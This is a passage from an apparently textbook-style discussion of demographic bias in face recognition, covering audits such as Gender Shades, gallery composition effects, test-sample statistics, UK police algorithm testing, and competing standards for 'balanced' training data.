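The best-known test of this kind is *Gender Shades*, in which Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) examined three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. They first looked at existing benchmarks. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of celebrity photographs, was an estimated 77.5% male and 83.5% white. One face-recognition system had reached 97.35% accuracy on it, but its developers had not reported accuracy by race or sex.

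Many collections of face images began with a face detector, a program that finds faces in web images. If a detector often misses dark-skinned faces, few of them enter the benchmark, and later tests can't reveal the problem. The US government's IJB-A benchmark was assembled without a detector and designed for geographic diversity, but Buolamwini and Gebru found that only 4.4% of its 500 people were darker-skinned women.

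They therefore built their own benchmark, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because these countries had many women in parliament and their populations tend to have either dark or light skin. The photographs were public, and most showed a person facing the camera in steady light.

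The researchers grouped people by skin type because racial categories differ between countries and cover a wide range of skin tones. Three annotators labelled each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types, and a dermatologist decided the final labels. The researchers counted types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. The annotators inferred sex from names, titles and appearance, and used only two categories because the commercial programs did.

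In April and May 2017 the researchers ran the photographs through programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The table shows the percentage of each group that each program misclassified.

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
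| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Grouping the results by sex alone or by skin type alone would have understated the problem. IBM's program misclassified 20.3% of all women and 22.4% of all darker-skinned people, but 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

Averages on the older benchmarks would have hidden much of this. The next table applies IBM's four error rates to the mix of people in each benchmark. Adience is a collection that other researchers made for classifying age and sex.

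| Benchmark | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | IBM's overall error with this mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-A | 4.4% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 59.4% | 5.1% |
| Adience | 7.4% | 6.4% | 44.6% | 41.6% | 6.6% |
| Pilot Parliaments | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% | 12.1% |

With the same error rates for every group, the overall figure more than doubles between IJB-A and the new benchmark. (The program's real results on the older collections would differ because the photographs do.)

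Differences in picture quality between countries can't explain the whole gap in error rates. The European parliaments' photographs tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru also compared error rates within the 437 South African photographs, which had consistent lighting and included people of both skin groups. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women, Face++'s 36.0% and IBM's 33.1%. No program misclassified any lighter-skinned women or more than 1.6% of lighter-skinned men.

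However, the study could not identify the cause, because the companies did not disclose their training data and the researchers could only submit photographs and read the results. The researchers suggest that darker skin may be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rarer in the training data, but they could not test this. The classifiers' architecture or loss function might also have contributed.

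The threshold might also explain the gap in error rates between women and men. Face++ misclassified 21.3% of women as male but only 0.7% of men as female. A different threshold would have produced fewer errors for women and more for men, without any change to the data or the network. Customers could not try this because the companies had fixed the thresholds.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results the next year in *Actionable Auditing*. All three companies had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% for Microsoft, from 34.5% to 4.1% for Face++, and from 34.7% to 17.0% for IBM. Raji and Buolamwini also tested programs from two companies that the first study had not named. Amazon's misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%.

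This suggests that public testing prompted the improvements, since general progress in the field should have helped Amazon and Kairos too. But the companies may have differed in other ways, and an outside test can't show whether they changed their data, their networks or their thresholds. The second test also reused the first test's portraits, so it can't show how much the programs had improved on less orderly pictures.

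### Searching a gallery of faces

In the face-verification experiments described earlier, the system compared two photographs at a time. Police more often need identification, in which a system compares a photograph of an unknown person, called the probe, with a gallery of known people. The mix of people in the test matters more in identification, because everyone in the gallery is a possible wrong match. In verification, adding men to the test doesn't affect the error rate for women.

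In *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification*, Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022) varied the ratio of men to women separately in the training data and the gallery (the test photographs searched for a match). They used CelebA photographs and six models, combining each of three networks with each of two loss functions. Each training set had 3,967 people and about 70,000 images. For every test photograph, they checked whether the model's closest match among the other test photographs showed the same person.

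They first tested the models on a balanced gallery of 812 people. These are the results for MobileFaceNet, a small network, trained with the CosFace loss function.

| Men in training data | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.8% | 93.8% |
| 10% | 94.1% | 93.9% |
| 50% | 96.1% | 94.0% |
| 90% | 96.8% | 92.4% |
| 100% | 96.8% | 88.7% |

The accuracy gap between men and women closed in all six models when the training data were about 10% men and 90% women. In this model, it closed only because accuracy for men fell, by two points compared with training on equal numbers of men and women, while accuracy for women did not improve. Adding women to the training data helped most when there were few or none. Raising their share from zero to 10% improved accuracy for women by 3.7 points, and raising it from 10% to 50% added only 1.6.

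Cherepanova and colleagues also kept the number of men and women equal and varied how many photographs each person had. Accuracy for men and women was then closest to equal when about 20% of the training photographs showed men.

Raising a group's share of the gallery had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy for that group. The researchers tested models trained on equal numbers of men and women on galleries of 406 people. For a larger network, ResNet-152, trained with the ArcFace loss, accuracy for women was 95.0% when women made up 10% of the gallery and 92.0% when they made up 90%. Accuracy for men also fell as their share rose.

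This happens because these systems rarely confuse a man with a woman, so most wrong matches are with people of the same sex. Suppose each stranger of the same sex has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching the probe more closely than the right picture does. Someone with 100 such strangers in the gallery has about a 1% chance of a wrong match, and someone with 900 has an 8.6% chance (1 − 0.9999⁹⁰⁰). The effect in the experiment was much smaller but in the same direction.

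Extra photographs of the same people helped instead, because each one was another chance to find the right person. Accuracy for women was 79.8% when photographs of women made up 20% of the gallery and 91.2% when they made up 80%.

These effects can mislead a developer who follows the standard practice of collecting one dataset and splitting it at random into training and test data. If women are rare in the dataset, they will be rare in both parts. The model will be worse at recognizing women because it trained on few of them, but they will also be easier to find because the gallery contains few of them. The table shows the error rate for women divided by the error rate for men, again for ResNet-152 with ArcFace.

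| Men in training data | Ratio on a balanced gallery | Ratio on a gallery with the same mix as the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.97 | 1.67 |
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| 50% | 1.57 | 1.64 |
| 70% | 2.04 | 1.73 |
| 90% | 2.70 | 1.46 |

On a balanced gallery, the model trained on 90% men made errors on 18.6% of women's photographs and 6.9% of men's. On a gallery that was also 90% men, the rates were 9.4% and 6.4%, so a large gap looked fairly small. A matching gallery could also exaggerate a gap, as it did when it made the nearly even model in the first row look biased against women. A developer who relied on matching galleries would see a similar ratio for all five models and might conclude that the training mix made no difference.

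Gallery size can't explain the pattern. The matching galleries had half as many people as the balanced one, which generally lowers error rates, but the ratio barely changed for the model trained on equal numbers. When the imbalance was in photographs per person, the two effects added up instead of cancelling. With men in 80% of the photographs, the ratio rose from 3.2 on a balanced gallery to 6.0 on a matching one.

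Cherepanova and colleagues also tested untrained networks with random weights. These were still more accurate for men on a balanced test set. Unequal training can't have caused that gap, so something in the photographs, or in how the networks process them, must have made men easier to match. The researchers don't identify the cause, but it may include hair, which Albiero and colleagues found hides more of women's faces in other collections.

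### How many people a test needs

A gap between two groups in a test may also be due to chance. If a model makes errors on a share p of the n people tested, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

An error rate of 5% measured on 100 people has a margin of error of about 4.3 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be 1% or 9%. The margin falls to about 1.4 points with 1,000 people and 0.43 with 10,000. A developer needs a hundred times as many people to make the margin ten times smaller.

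The margin of error for the difference between two groups depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. If a test includes 10,000 people from group A and 100 from group B, and both groups have a 5% error rate, the margin for the difference is about 4.3 points. Adding another million people from group A would hardly reduce it.

If the true error rates are 5% for group A and 7% for group B, the developer needs to test about 1,100 people from each group to get a margin of error as small as the gap. Even then, the test would miss the gap about half the time. Testing all 189 combinations of age, race and sex in Bahiru and colleagues' dataset with 1,100 faces each would take about 200,000 faces.

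The formula works poorly when there are very few errors. As a rule of thumb, if a model makes no errors on n people, its true error rate is probably below 3/n. In *Gender Shades*, Microsoft's program made no errors on about 385 lighter-skinned men, so its true error rate for similar pictures was probably below 0.8%. It also made no errors on the 27 or so lighter-skinned women from South Africa, but that is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 11%.

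The gap for darker-skinned women was far too large to be due to chance. Gender Shades tested about 270 of them, so IBM's 34.7% error rate has a margin of error of 5.7 points. The older benchmark, IJB-A, had only 22 darker-skinned women. The margin there would have been about 20 points, so reporting its results by group would not have measured the gap well.

Small test groups can also make error rates appear to differ when they don't. If a model's true error rate is 5% in each of 20 groups and the developer tests 100 people from each, the worst group will typically have a measured error rate of about 9%. Worst-group accuracy is especially sensitive to this because it uses only the group with the lowest measured accuracy, which may be lowest by chance.

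Several photographs of one person give less information than photographs of several people. In a British test of police face searches, 60 Black women supplied the photographs for roughly 590 searches, and 9.9% of the searches produced a false match. If the searches had been independent, the standard error of that rate would be about 1.2 percentage points. The testers put it at 2.6, because a woman who resembles someone in the gallery tends to do so in all her pictures. The 590 searches therefore gave about as much information as 130 independent ones.

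### Wrong answers in the test data

Test labels can be wrong just as training labels can, and even random mistakes tend to shrink a gap. Suppose a model's true error rates are 5% for group A and 15% for group B, and 10% of the test labels in each group are wrong at random. When a label is wrong, the test counts a correct answer as an error and an error as a correct answer. The measured error rates are therefore

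A: 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14%

B: 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 22%

Wrong labels in test data can hide a difference in error rates between two groups. Suppose a binary classifier's true error rate is ten points higher for group B than for group A. If 10% of each group's labels are wrong, independently of the classifier's errors, the measured gap is eight points. If A's labels are worse than B's, a gap can disappear entirely. For example, a true error rate of 5% for A with 10% wrong labels gives a measured rate of 14%, the same as a true rate of 14% for B with perfect labels.

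Recording people in the wrong group has a similar effect. Suppose the two groups are the same size and the dataset records a tenth of each as members of the other. The group recorded as A then has an error rate of 6% and the group recorded as B has 14%, so the measured gap is again eight points.

The most serious mistakes are those the test data share with the training data. Suppose 100 women and 100 men in a test have a painful condition, and doctors have diagnosed all the men but only 80 of the women. A model trained on similar diagnoses finds exactly the people the doctors found. Measured against the doctors' labels, its false negative rate is 0% for both sexes, but its actual rate is 0% for men and 20% for women.

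A better model that finds all 100 women would score worse on this test, because the 20 extra women would count as false positives. A developer who chose by test results would reject it. To avoid this, the developer needs labels from another source, such as a later scan or a second examination of some patients by specialists.

Identity is easier to check than illness or creditworthiness. When volunteers pose for a face-recognition test, the testers know who is in each picture. They can also ask the volunteers for their ethnicity and sex instead of judging from appearance.

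### Testing police face searches in Britain

British police use face recognition to compare pictures from sources such as security cameras and phones with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They make around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The government asked the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to test the algorithm, which came from the company Cognitec.

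The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test. The probes were photographs of 401 people, mostly recruited through agencies for actors and extras, with some teenage police cadets. The participants had consented and described their own ethnicity. The gallery held about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 from each of six groups: Asian, Black and white women and men. In 3,513 searches the gallery included a photograph of the person, and in another 3,914 it did not.

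When the right photograph was in the gallery, the algorithm ranked it first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches (99.9%). That measure alone would have shown no meaningful gap between any groups. But a search always has a closest match, even when the person isn't in the gallery, so a system needs a threshold for how close a match must be before it returns anyone. In the table, the true positive rate is the share of searches that returned the right person when that person was in the gallery, and the false positive rate is the share that returned someone when the person was not.

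| Threshold | True positive rate: Asian, Black, white | False positive rate: Asian, Black, white |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97.9%, 86.9%, 91.3% | 0.0%, 0.0%, 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 99.2%, 96.8%, 96.9% | 0.2%, 0.6%, 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.4%, 99.2%, 98.7% | 4.0%, 5.5%, 0.04% |
| 0.70 | 100%, 99.8%, 99.7% | 43.7%, 51.0%, 11.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and at most 0.1% for white women and white men. These errors mostly affect people in the database, who may become suspects because they resemble someone else. The Home Office says that at the setting police use, the algorithm finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, that success rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

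The National Physical Laboratory also calculated who would appear as the top false match at a threshold of 0.70. With equal numbers of searches for each group, 37% of these matches would be Black women and 4% white men. If the searches had the same demographic mix as recent arrests, the figures would be 9% and 29%. The laboratory concludes that the choice of people to search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm. But Black women made up about 1% of those arrests and white men 69%, so Black women would still appear far more often than their share of the searches.

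The test gallery was also much smaller and more evenly mixed than the real database. If the database resembled recent arrests, it would contain roughly 190,000 photographs of Black women and 13 million of white men, compared with 30,000 of each in the test. By the reasoning in Cherepanova and colleagues' gallery experiment, false matches would increase for both groups, but more for white men. The test therefore compares the groups under equal conditions and does not predict how often police searches will wrongly select someone from each group.

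The National Physical Laboratory counts a system as equitable if differences between groups are absent, too small to matter in use, or not statistically significant. Whether a difference is statistically significant depends on the size of the test as well as on the algorithm. At a threshold of 0.85, for example, the false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white people, but the laboratory judged the differences at this setting too small to count as significant. They might have been significant in a test with several thousand volunteers.

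The same caution applies to the government's replacement algorithm, made by Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test reports that the algorithm, at some settings, was highly accurate and showed "no significant demographic variation in performance". That is encouraging, though a small difference may remain.

### What happened after the test

A test can reveal a gap without leading to a quick remedy. The government published the results on December 4, 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before.

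Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reported from internal documents that the bias had been known for more than a year. Police forces had argued against a measure to reduce it, complaining that the more accurate version of the system produced fewer potential suspects. They faced a trade-off because, as the table above shows, a higher threshold removes false matches but also some correct ones.

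The Home Office said that trained staff check every possible match and look for other evidence before acting. The laboratory tested only the algorithm, so its results did not measure how well those checks work. Police inspectors examined the checks in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on a report in the Guardian, says the inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a match was not evidence. They also found that some investigators had acted without making enough further enquiries, and that some users had submitted blurred pictures or pictures with several faces.

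The inspectors also reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. A week earlier, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) had announced new legislation and an independent watchdog. According to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), Essex Police paused its live face recognition, which scans people as they pass a camera, after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks.

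### When measures of fairness disagree

Even with good test data, people can disagree about how biased a system is. In the British results, a threshold of 0.90 gave every group the same false positive rate, but the system identified Asian people more reliably than Black people. At 0.80, the true positive rates were nearly equal, but the system produced far more false matches for Asian and Black people than for white people. Neither setting satisfies equalized odds, which requires both rates to be equal across groups.

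As in the earlier comparison of face-verification models, a ratio and a difference can give opposite results. When the threshold fell from 0.80 to 0.70, the difference in false positive rates between Black and white people grew from 5.5 to 39.4 percentage points, but the ratio fell from about 140 to 4.4.

The ratio of 140 is also very uncertain. The standard error of the 0.04% rate for white people was as large as the rate, as one would expect if all the false matches came from a single person's photographs. One more such person could halve the ratio, and one fewer could make it infinite.

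*Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research in which the testing company Fime and academic partners found no single fairness metric reliable for assessing demographic bias in face recognition systems. If a certificate is based on one metric, whether a system passes could therefore depend on which metric the certifier chose.

### Recent benchmarks

Face recognition is improving, but *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that differences between demographic groups persisted in NIST's face verification tests as of September 2026, although the most accurate algorithms had changed.

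NIST's tests can rank algorithms and measure gaps, but finding the cause of a gap requires more information about each picture. Sony AI designed its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which *Nature* published in November 2025, partly for this purpose. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, who all consented to the use of their images. Participants reported characteristics such as their age, ancestry and pronouns, and the dataset also records details such as hairstyle, lighting and camera settings.

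With these details, researchers can compare people who differ in one respect but are similar in others. Sony's team found that some models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, and traced this partly to the greater variety of their hairstyles. A developer could then collect training pictures with more varied hairstyles, since adding more women might not provide that variety. But the benchmark includes fewer than 2,000 people, too few to measure small gaps in groups that combine several characteristics, such as older women with one kind of ancestry and one hairstyle.

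## What should "balanced" data mean?

A dataset can be balanced by one standard and badly unbalanced by another. *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Deng, 2019) introduced two collections of celebrity photographs that are balanced by different standards. BUPT-Globalface has 2 million images of 38,000 people, in roughly the racial proportions of the world's population. BUPT-Balancedface, which several experiments described earlier used, has 1.3 million images of 28,000 people, with about 7,000 people in each of four racial groups.

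Wang and Deng trained the same network on each collection and tested it on Racial Faces in the Wild. The table shows its accuracy with two loss functions, the older softmax and the newer ArcFace.

| | Softmax, Globalface | Softmax, Balancedface | ArcFace, Globalface | ArcFace, Balancedface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 95.6% | 94.2% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Indian | 92.0% | 92.8% | 95.7% | 94.7% |
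| Asian | 90.9% | 91.2% | 94.6% | 93.7% |
| African | 90.0% | 91.4% | 93.9% | 94.0% |
| Gap between best and worst (points) | 5.6 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

With softmax, training on Balancedface gave higher accuracy for three groups and lower accuracy for Caucasian faces. With ArcFace, it gave almost the same accuracy for African faces and lower accuracy for the other three groups, so the gap narrowed almost entirely because those three groups did worse. Balancedface also has 35% fewer images, which may explain part of the loss.

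Anyone who calls one of these collections "balanced" therefore has to say what the balance is for.

### Matching the population served

One answer is that data should mirror the people a classifier will be used on. If the test data has the same mix of people, the overall error rate on the test predicts the overall error rate in use. If the base rates in the training data match too, a lender can take a score of 30% to mean that about 30 in 100 such applicants will repay.

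It is hard to decide which population the data should match. Wang and Deng estimate that East Asia and India have 44% of the world's population but supplied only 8% of the people in common training collections, a distortion that Globalface corrects. But few face-recognition systems serve a population with the same makeup as the world's. Globalface matches the people who use an airport in Nairobi or a bank in Lisbon no better than many other collections do.

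Even a lender that knows its applicants well may have no data that matches them, because it learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. As Atif and Giudici note in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026), developers often train credit models on accepted applicants alone. Even a perfect random sample of the lender's repayment records would represent its past borrowers rather than the people who will apply next year.

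People often call matching data "representative", but the word has several meanings. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces its history in statistics. In 1895 the statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer proposed that a carefully planned sample, which he described as an "approximate miniature", could stand in for a full count of the population. Some of his colleagues thought the idea dangerous.

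No sample can match its population in every respect. Chasalow and Levy illustrate this with a Jorge Luis Borges story about a congress meant to represent everyone on Earth. One delegate might represent cattlemen, Uruguayans or men with red beards, and in the end the only adequate congress is the world itself. Someone has to choose which characteristics matter, and that choice can exclude people. In *Middletown*, a famous 1929 study of an American city, the researchers said they had looked for a city as representative as possible of American life, but they left its Black residents out of their results.

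In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman addressed part of the problem by applying the word "representative" to the method of sampling rather than to the sample. A researcher can select some groups more often than others, as long as the chances of selection are known, and then weight the results to correct for the difference.

Suppose 90% of a lender's applicants belong to group A and 10% to group B. The lender tests its model on 500 people from each group and finds error rates of 6% and 13%. Weighting these rates by each group's share of applicants gives an estimated error rate in use of 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 13% = 6.7%, compared with a plain average of 9.5%. The lender can thus use a test set with equal numbers from each group to estimate the error rate for all applicants as well as for each group. Testing 900 people from A and 100 from B instead would have increased the margin of error for group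 B from about 2.9 percentage points to about 6.6.

Matching the population and collecting equal numbers from each group therefore conflict less than they seem to, at least in test data. But weighting can restore only the proportions that the developer knows. If the people from group B in the test data are unusually young, weighting by group will not correct that.

### Equal numbers in each group

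Balancedface is based on a different idea, that each group should supply the same amount of information, however many people belong to it. No group then dominates the average loss just by being large, and a developer can measure every group's error rate with similar precision. Chasalow and Levy point out that some researchers also call this "representative". Buolamwini and Raji, for instance, use "user-representative" for a dataset that represents each subgroup of users equally.

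The makeup of a dataset with equal numbers per group depends heavily on how the groups are defined. Asian people make up a quarter of Balancedface. If Wang and Deng had divided them into East Asian and Southeast Asian people and collected 7,000 of each, Asian people would have made up 14,000 of 35,000, or 40%, and the groups would still have been equal in size. The same division would not have changed the Asian share of Globalface, because two parts of a population together have the same share as the whole.

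Groups with equal numbers in the data can also differ in how hard their faces are to recognize. In Globalface, Asian people far outnumber Indian people, yet all the ordinary loss functions that Wang and Deng tried gave lower accuracy for Asian faces than for Indian faces. Asian faces remained harder when the numbers were equal.

### Independence of group and label

A third standard is joint balance, which removes the model's incentive to use group membership as a shortcut to the answer.

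Developers usually use the two BUPT collections for a task in which joint balance is impossible. The label is the person's identity, and every person belongs to one racial group, so the label always determines the group.

For other tasks, a dataset can have joint balance without equal numbers of people in each group, or the reverse. Suppose a developer used the photographs to train a classifier that recognizes smiles. If half the people in every group in Globalface were smiling, it would have joint balance even though its groups differ in size. If 60% of Asian people and 40% of African people in Balancedface were smiling, it would have equal groups but not joint balance.

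The main objection to joint balance is that it distorts scores when base rates really differ among the people a classifier will serve. In the earlier example of 1,000 loan records, joint balance gave an applicant with a 30% chance of repaying a score of 57%. A lender might accept that distortion if it believed the difference in base rates came from faulty records or unfair treatment, but it would need evidence beyond the numbers to justify that belief.

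### Enough data for equal or acceptable accuracy

A developer might ignore proportions and ask whether the data lead to acceptable results for every group. Ceccon and colleagues cite a 2021 international standard that similarly defines data bias as properties of data that, if unaddressed, lead to systems that perform better or worse for different groups.

Equal accuracy across groups is the standard closest to what users care about, but it makes balance depend on the model as well as the data. Wang and Deng showed this with a training method that adjusts the margin, the distance by which the loss function pushes photographs of different people apart. Their method keeps the margin fixed for Caucasian faces and varies it for other groups, usually choosing larger margins where the network separates people less well. With ordinary softmax, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest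 accuracy was 5.6 points after training on Globalface and 3.0 after training on Balancedface. With a softmax-based version of their method, the gaps were 1.0 and 0.6. By this standard, Globalface with the new method was better balanced than Balancedface without it.

Which collection is better also depends on whether the aim is equal accuracy across groups or the highest possible accuracy for the worst-served group. With ArcFace, Balancedface gives the smaller gap, but accuracy for the worst-served group is about the same with both collections (93.7% and 93.9%). A developer using ArcFace would therefore have reason to prefer Balancedface only if the aim were equal accuracy.

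How many examples should come from each group, then? Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, worked out an answer for a simple case. Two groups share one linear model, which predicts a number such as future income by multiplying each feature by a coefficient and adding up the results. A planner first decides how much weight to give each group's errors. The planner then has to estimate the model from a limited number of records. In its simplest form, their rule for dividing those records is

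n(A) / n(B) = [w(A) × σ(A) × ρ(A)] / [w(B) × σ(B) × ρ(B)]

Here n is the number of records from a group, w the weight on its errors, σ the typical size of the unpredictable part of its outcomes, and ρ the spread of its features. Suppose the planner can collect 3,000 records and weights errors in both groups equally, and that outcomes in B are twice as unpredictable as in A but the features have the same spread. The rule then gives 1,000 records to A and 2,000 to B. If the planner doubles the weight on B's errors, the rule gives 600 to A and 2,400 to B.

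A group's share of the sample is therefore separate from its moral importance. A planner can take more records from group B simply because each one provides less information, so oversampling a group need not mean favouring it.

Fallah and colleagues also showed that equal sample sizes and equal exposure to estimation error are "distinct objectives". Suppose the shared model has one feature, and its estimated coefficient is 0.1 too high or too low. The feature is typically 1 unit from zero in group A and 3 units from zero in group B, so the error shifts a typical prediction by 0.1 in A and 0.3 in B. Under squared error, the loss function they studied, the average added loss is 0.01 for A and 0.09 for B. It doesn't matter which group's records led to the error, because both groups use the same coefficient. If the feature had the same spread in both groups, the average added loss would be the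 same even with very unequal samples.

This theory can also justify equal numbers. The rule above assumes that the planner already knows how the features vary in each group, perhaps from a large set of application forms. If the planner has to learn this from the same limited records, and the groups need very different models, the best division moves towards equal numbers, because the planner needs to know both groups well to find a good compromise between them.

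These results come from upper limits on the error of a linear model. Fallah and colleagues found similar mechanisms in logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, but a deep network trained on Balancedface is much further from the setting the theory covers. The rule is more useful as a reason to doubt that any fixed proportion is always right than as a guide to building a face dataset.

Collecting extra data from a badly served group can also harm its members. Chasalow and Levy warn that the pursuit of representative data can lead to exploitation and surveillance, particularly of the people least able to resist. Some people would rather a police face-recognition system had less data about them, even if it then made more mistakes.

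### Matching a world without past injustice

None of the standards so far settles whether it is acceptable to base decisions on the world as the data describe it. Chasalow and Levy, drawing on work by the historian Dan Bouk, describe a dispute over this question in the 1880s. American life insurers charged Black customers the same premiums as white customers but paid only two-thirds of the standard benefit. The insurers defended this with census figures that showed higher death rates among Black Americans.

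Campaigners won laws against the practice in several Northern states from 1884 onwards. They argued that data from the era of slavery could not predict the lives of free people, an objection that better and more recent data could in principle answer. They also argued that equal treatment was a right, whatever the death rates were, and no dataset could answer that argument.

Someone who accepts the second argument might want data that match a fairer world. The difficulty is that nobody can sample such a world, so developers have to make assumptions about it. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, set out to make those assumptions explicit. They distinguish three "spaces":

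- The construct space holds the qualities on which a decision-maker would like to base a decision, such as a student's determination. Nobody can observe these directly.
- The observed space holds the measurements that stand in for those qualities, such as a score on a questionnaire about determination.
- The decision space holds the outcomes, such as admission or rejection.

People disagree about how the construct space relates to the observed space. Some think the measurements reflect people's true qualities with little error, a view Friedler and colleagues call "what you see is what you get". Others think the measurements distort some groups more than others, and they often also assume that "we're all equal", meaning that the groups have essentially the same true qualities.

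Suppose 100 students from group A and 100 from group B take a college entrance test, and 50 from A and 30 from B pass. It may be that 50 students in each group are capable of the course and the test underrates 20 of those in B, or that only 30 students in B are capable. The recorded scores would be the same either way. Reweighting the data until both groups have a 50% pass rate would correct an error in the first case but introduce one in the second.

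Friedler and colleagues proved a result for each of the two views. If the measurements are accurate, a rule that treats people with similar records similarly will also treat people with similar true qualities similarly. If the groups are truly equal, a rule that gives them the same spread of outcomes does not discriminate between them. But if the groups differ, that rule can disadvantage the group with better true qualities.

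In face recognition, the correct answer is usually not in dispute, but the photographs may still be distorted. When Wang and Deng blurred the test photographs and added visual noise, the gap in accuracy between African and Caucasian faces widened, even for networks they had trained on Balancedface. Equal numbers of photographs are less likely to produce equal accuracy if poor pictures lose more of the useful detail in one group's faces.

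Friedler and colleagues let "We're all equal" mean either that the groups really have the same abilities or that a decision-maker should treat them as if they did, because any difference comes from circumstances beyond people's control. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) argue in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* that these two meanings should be separated. They add a "potential space" for the abilities people had the potential to develop when they were born. "Life's bias" affects how far people realize that potential, for example through unequal schools, and "measurement bias" affects how well a test records the result.

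The distinction changes what a developer should do with the college data. If the test underrates students in group B, a better test will give more accurate records and a smaller gap. If poor schools have left fewer students in B ready for the course, a better test will only measure the gap more precisely.

Hertweck and colleagues conclude that the causes of a difference between groups cannot alone determine whether to equalize selection rates. They give two counterexamples to the natural rule of equalizing rates exactly when the difference comes from injustice or faulty measurement. If a group has unjustly had no access to flight training, an airline should not put untrained people in the cockpit to equalize its hiring rates, though the injustice is a strong reason to offer training.

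Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, object more broadly. They argue that the construct space is unknowable, so claims about how far the data depart from it are meaningless. A lender may also care about whether people default, which it can observe, rather than an abstract quality such as creditworthiness. They say that collecting data to make groups look more alike produces a sample that no longer represents the real population. If developers alter the test data in the same way, the reported accuracy may not hold in use.

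The warning about test data is sound and applies to the synthetic-data experiments of Ma and colleagues. The objection to the construct space is also useful against claims of hidden equality that lack evidence. But even loan default is not fully observable, because lenders cannot see whether the people they refuse would have defaulted.

Where groups differ, accuracy must conflict with demographic parity but not with equalized odds, which a perfect model always meets. Poe and El Mestari therefore go too far when they argue that accuracy and similarity between groups must always conflict in such cases. Adding photographs of African people to a face collection gives the network more examples of real faces without changing the correct answers, so it doesn't misrepresent the world.

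One study applied rebalancing methods to simulated data. In one dataset, reweighing reduced the study's measure of the difference between two groups from about 2,356 to 370. This confirms that rebalancing changes the data a great deal, but the study did not report the accuracy of any classifier trained on the result.

### What people judge fair

Since the standards rest partly on values, researchers have asked people which results they find fair. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people about an imaginary program that detects cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". The 28 questions varied how accurate a model was when trained only on data from one race, and how much training data each race had. Some questions left out one or both of these details.

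In one question, the separate models were 88% accurate for Race A and 78% accurate for Race B, and Race A had three times as much data. Participants rated the fairness of three possible final systems from 1 to 7. One was 88% accurate for both races, another was 83% accurate for both, and the third kept the original accuracies of 88% and 78%.

When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred systems that treated the races alike. When their accuracy differed by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the difference. It scored significantly higher than the system that gave both races the average accuracy, but its lead over the system that raised both races to the higher accuracy was less certain.

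These judgements depended on which race had more data. When that race also had the higher accuracy, participants did not rate any of the three systems significantly higher than the others. When it had the lower accuracy, they more clearly preferred to keep the difference in accuracy. (The study's abstract suggests the opposite pattern, but the detailed results support this one.) Participants seem to have been more willing to accept a gap when a shortage of data could not explain it. This resembles the distinction Chen and colleagues drew between variance, which more examples reduce, and noise, which they do not.

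Participants tended to rate a system with 88% accuracy for both races below one that left Race B at 78%, which is puzzling because the first system is more accurate for Race B and no less accurate for Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that people judged each system against the original figures. Participants may also have doubted that a joint model could reach 88% for Race B.

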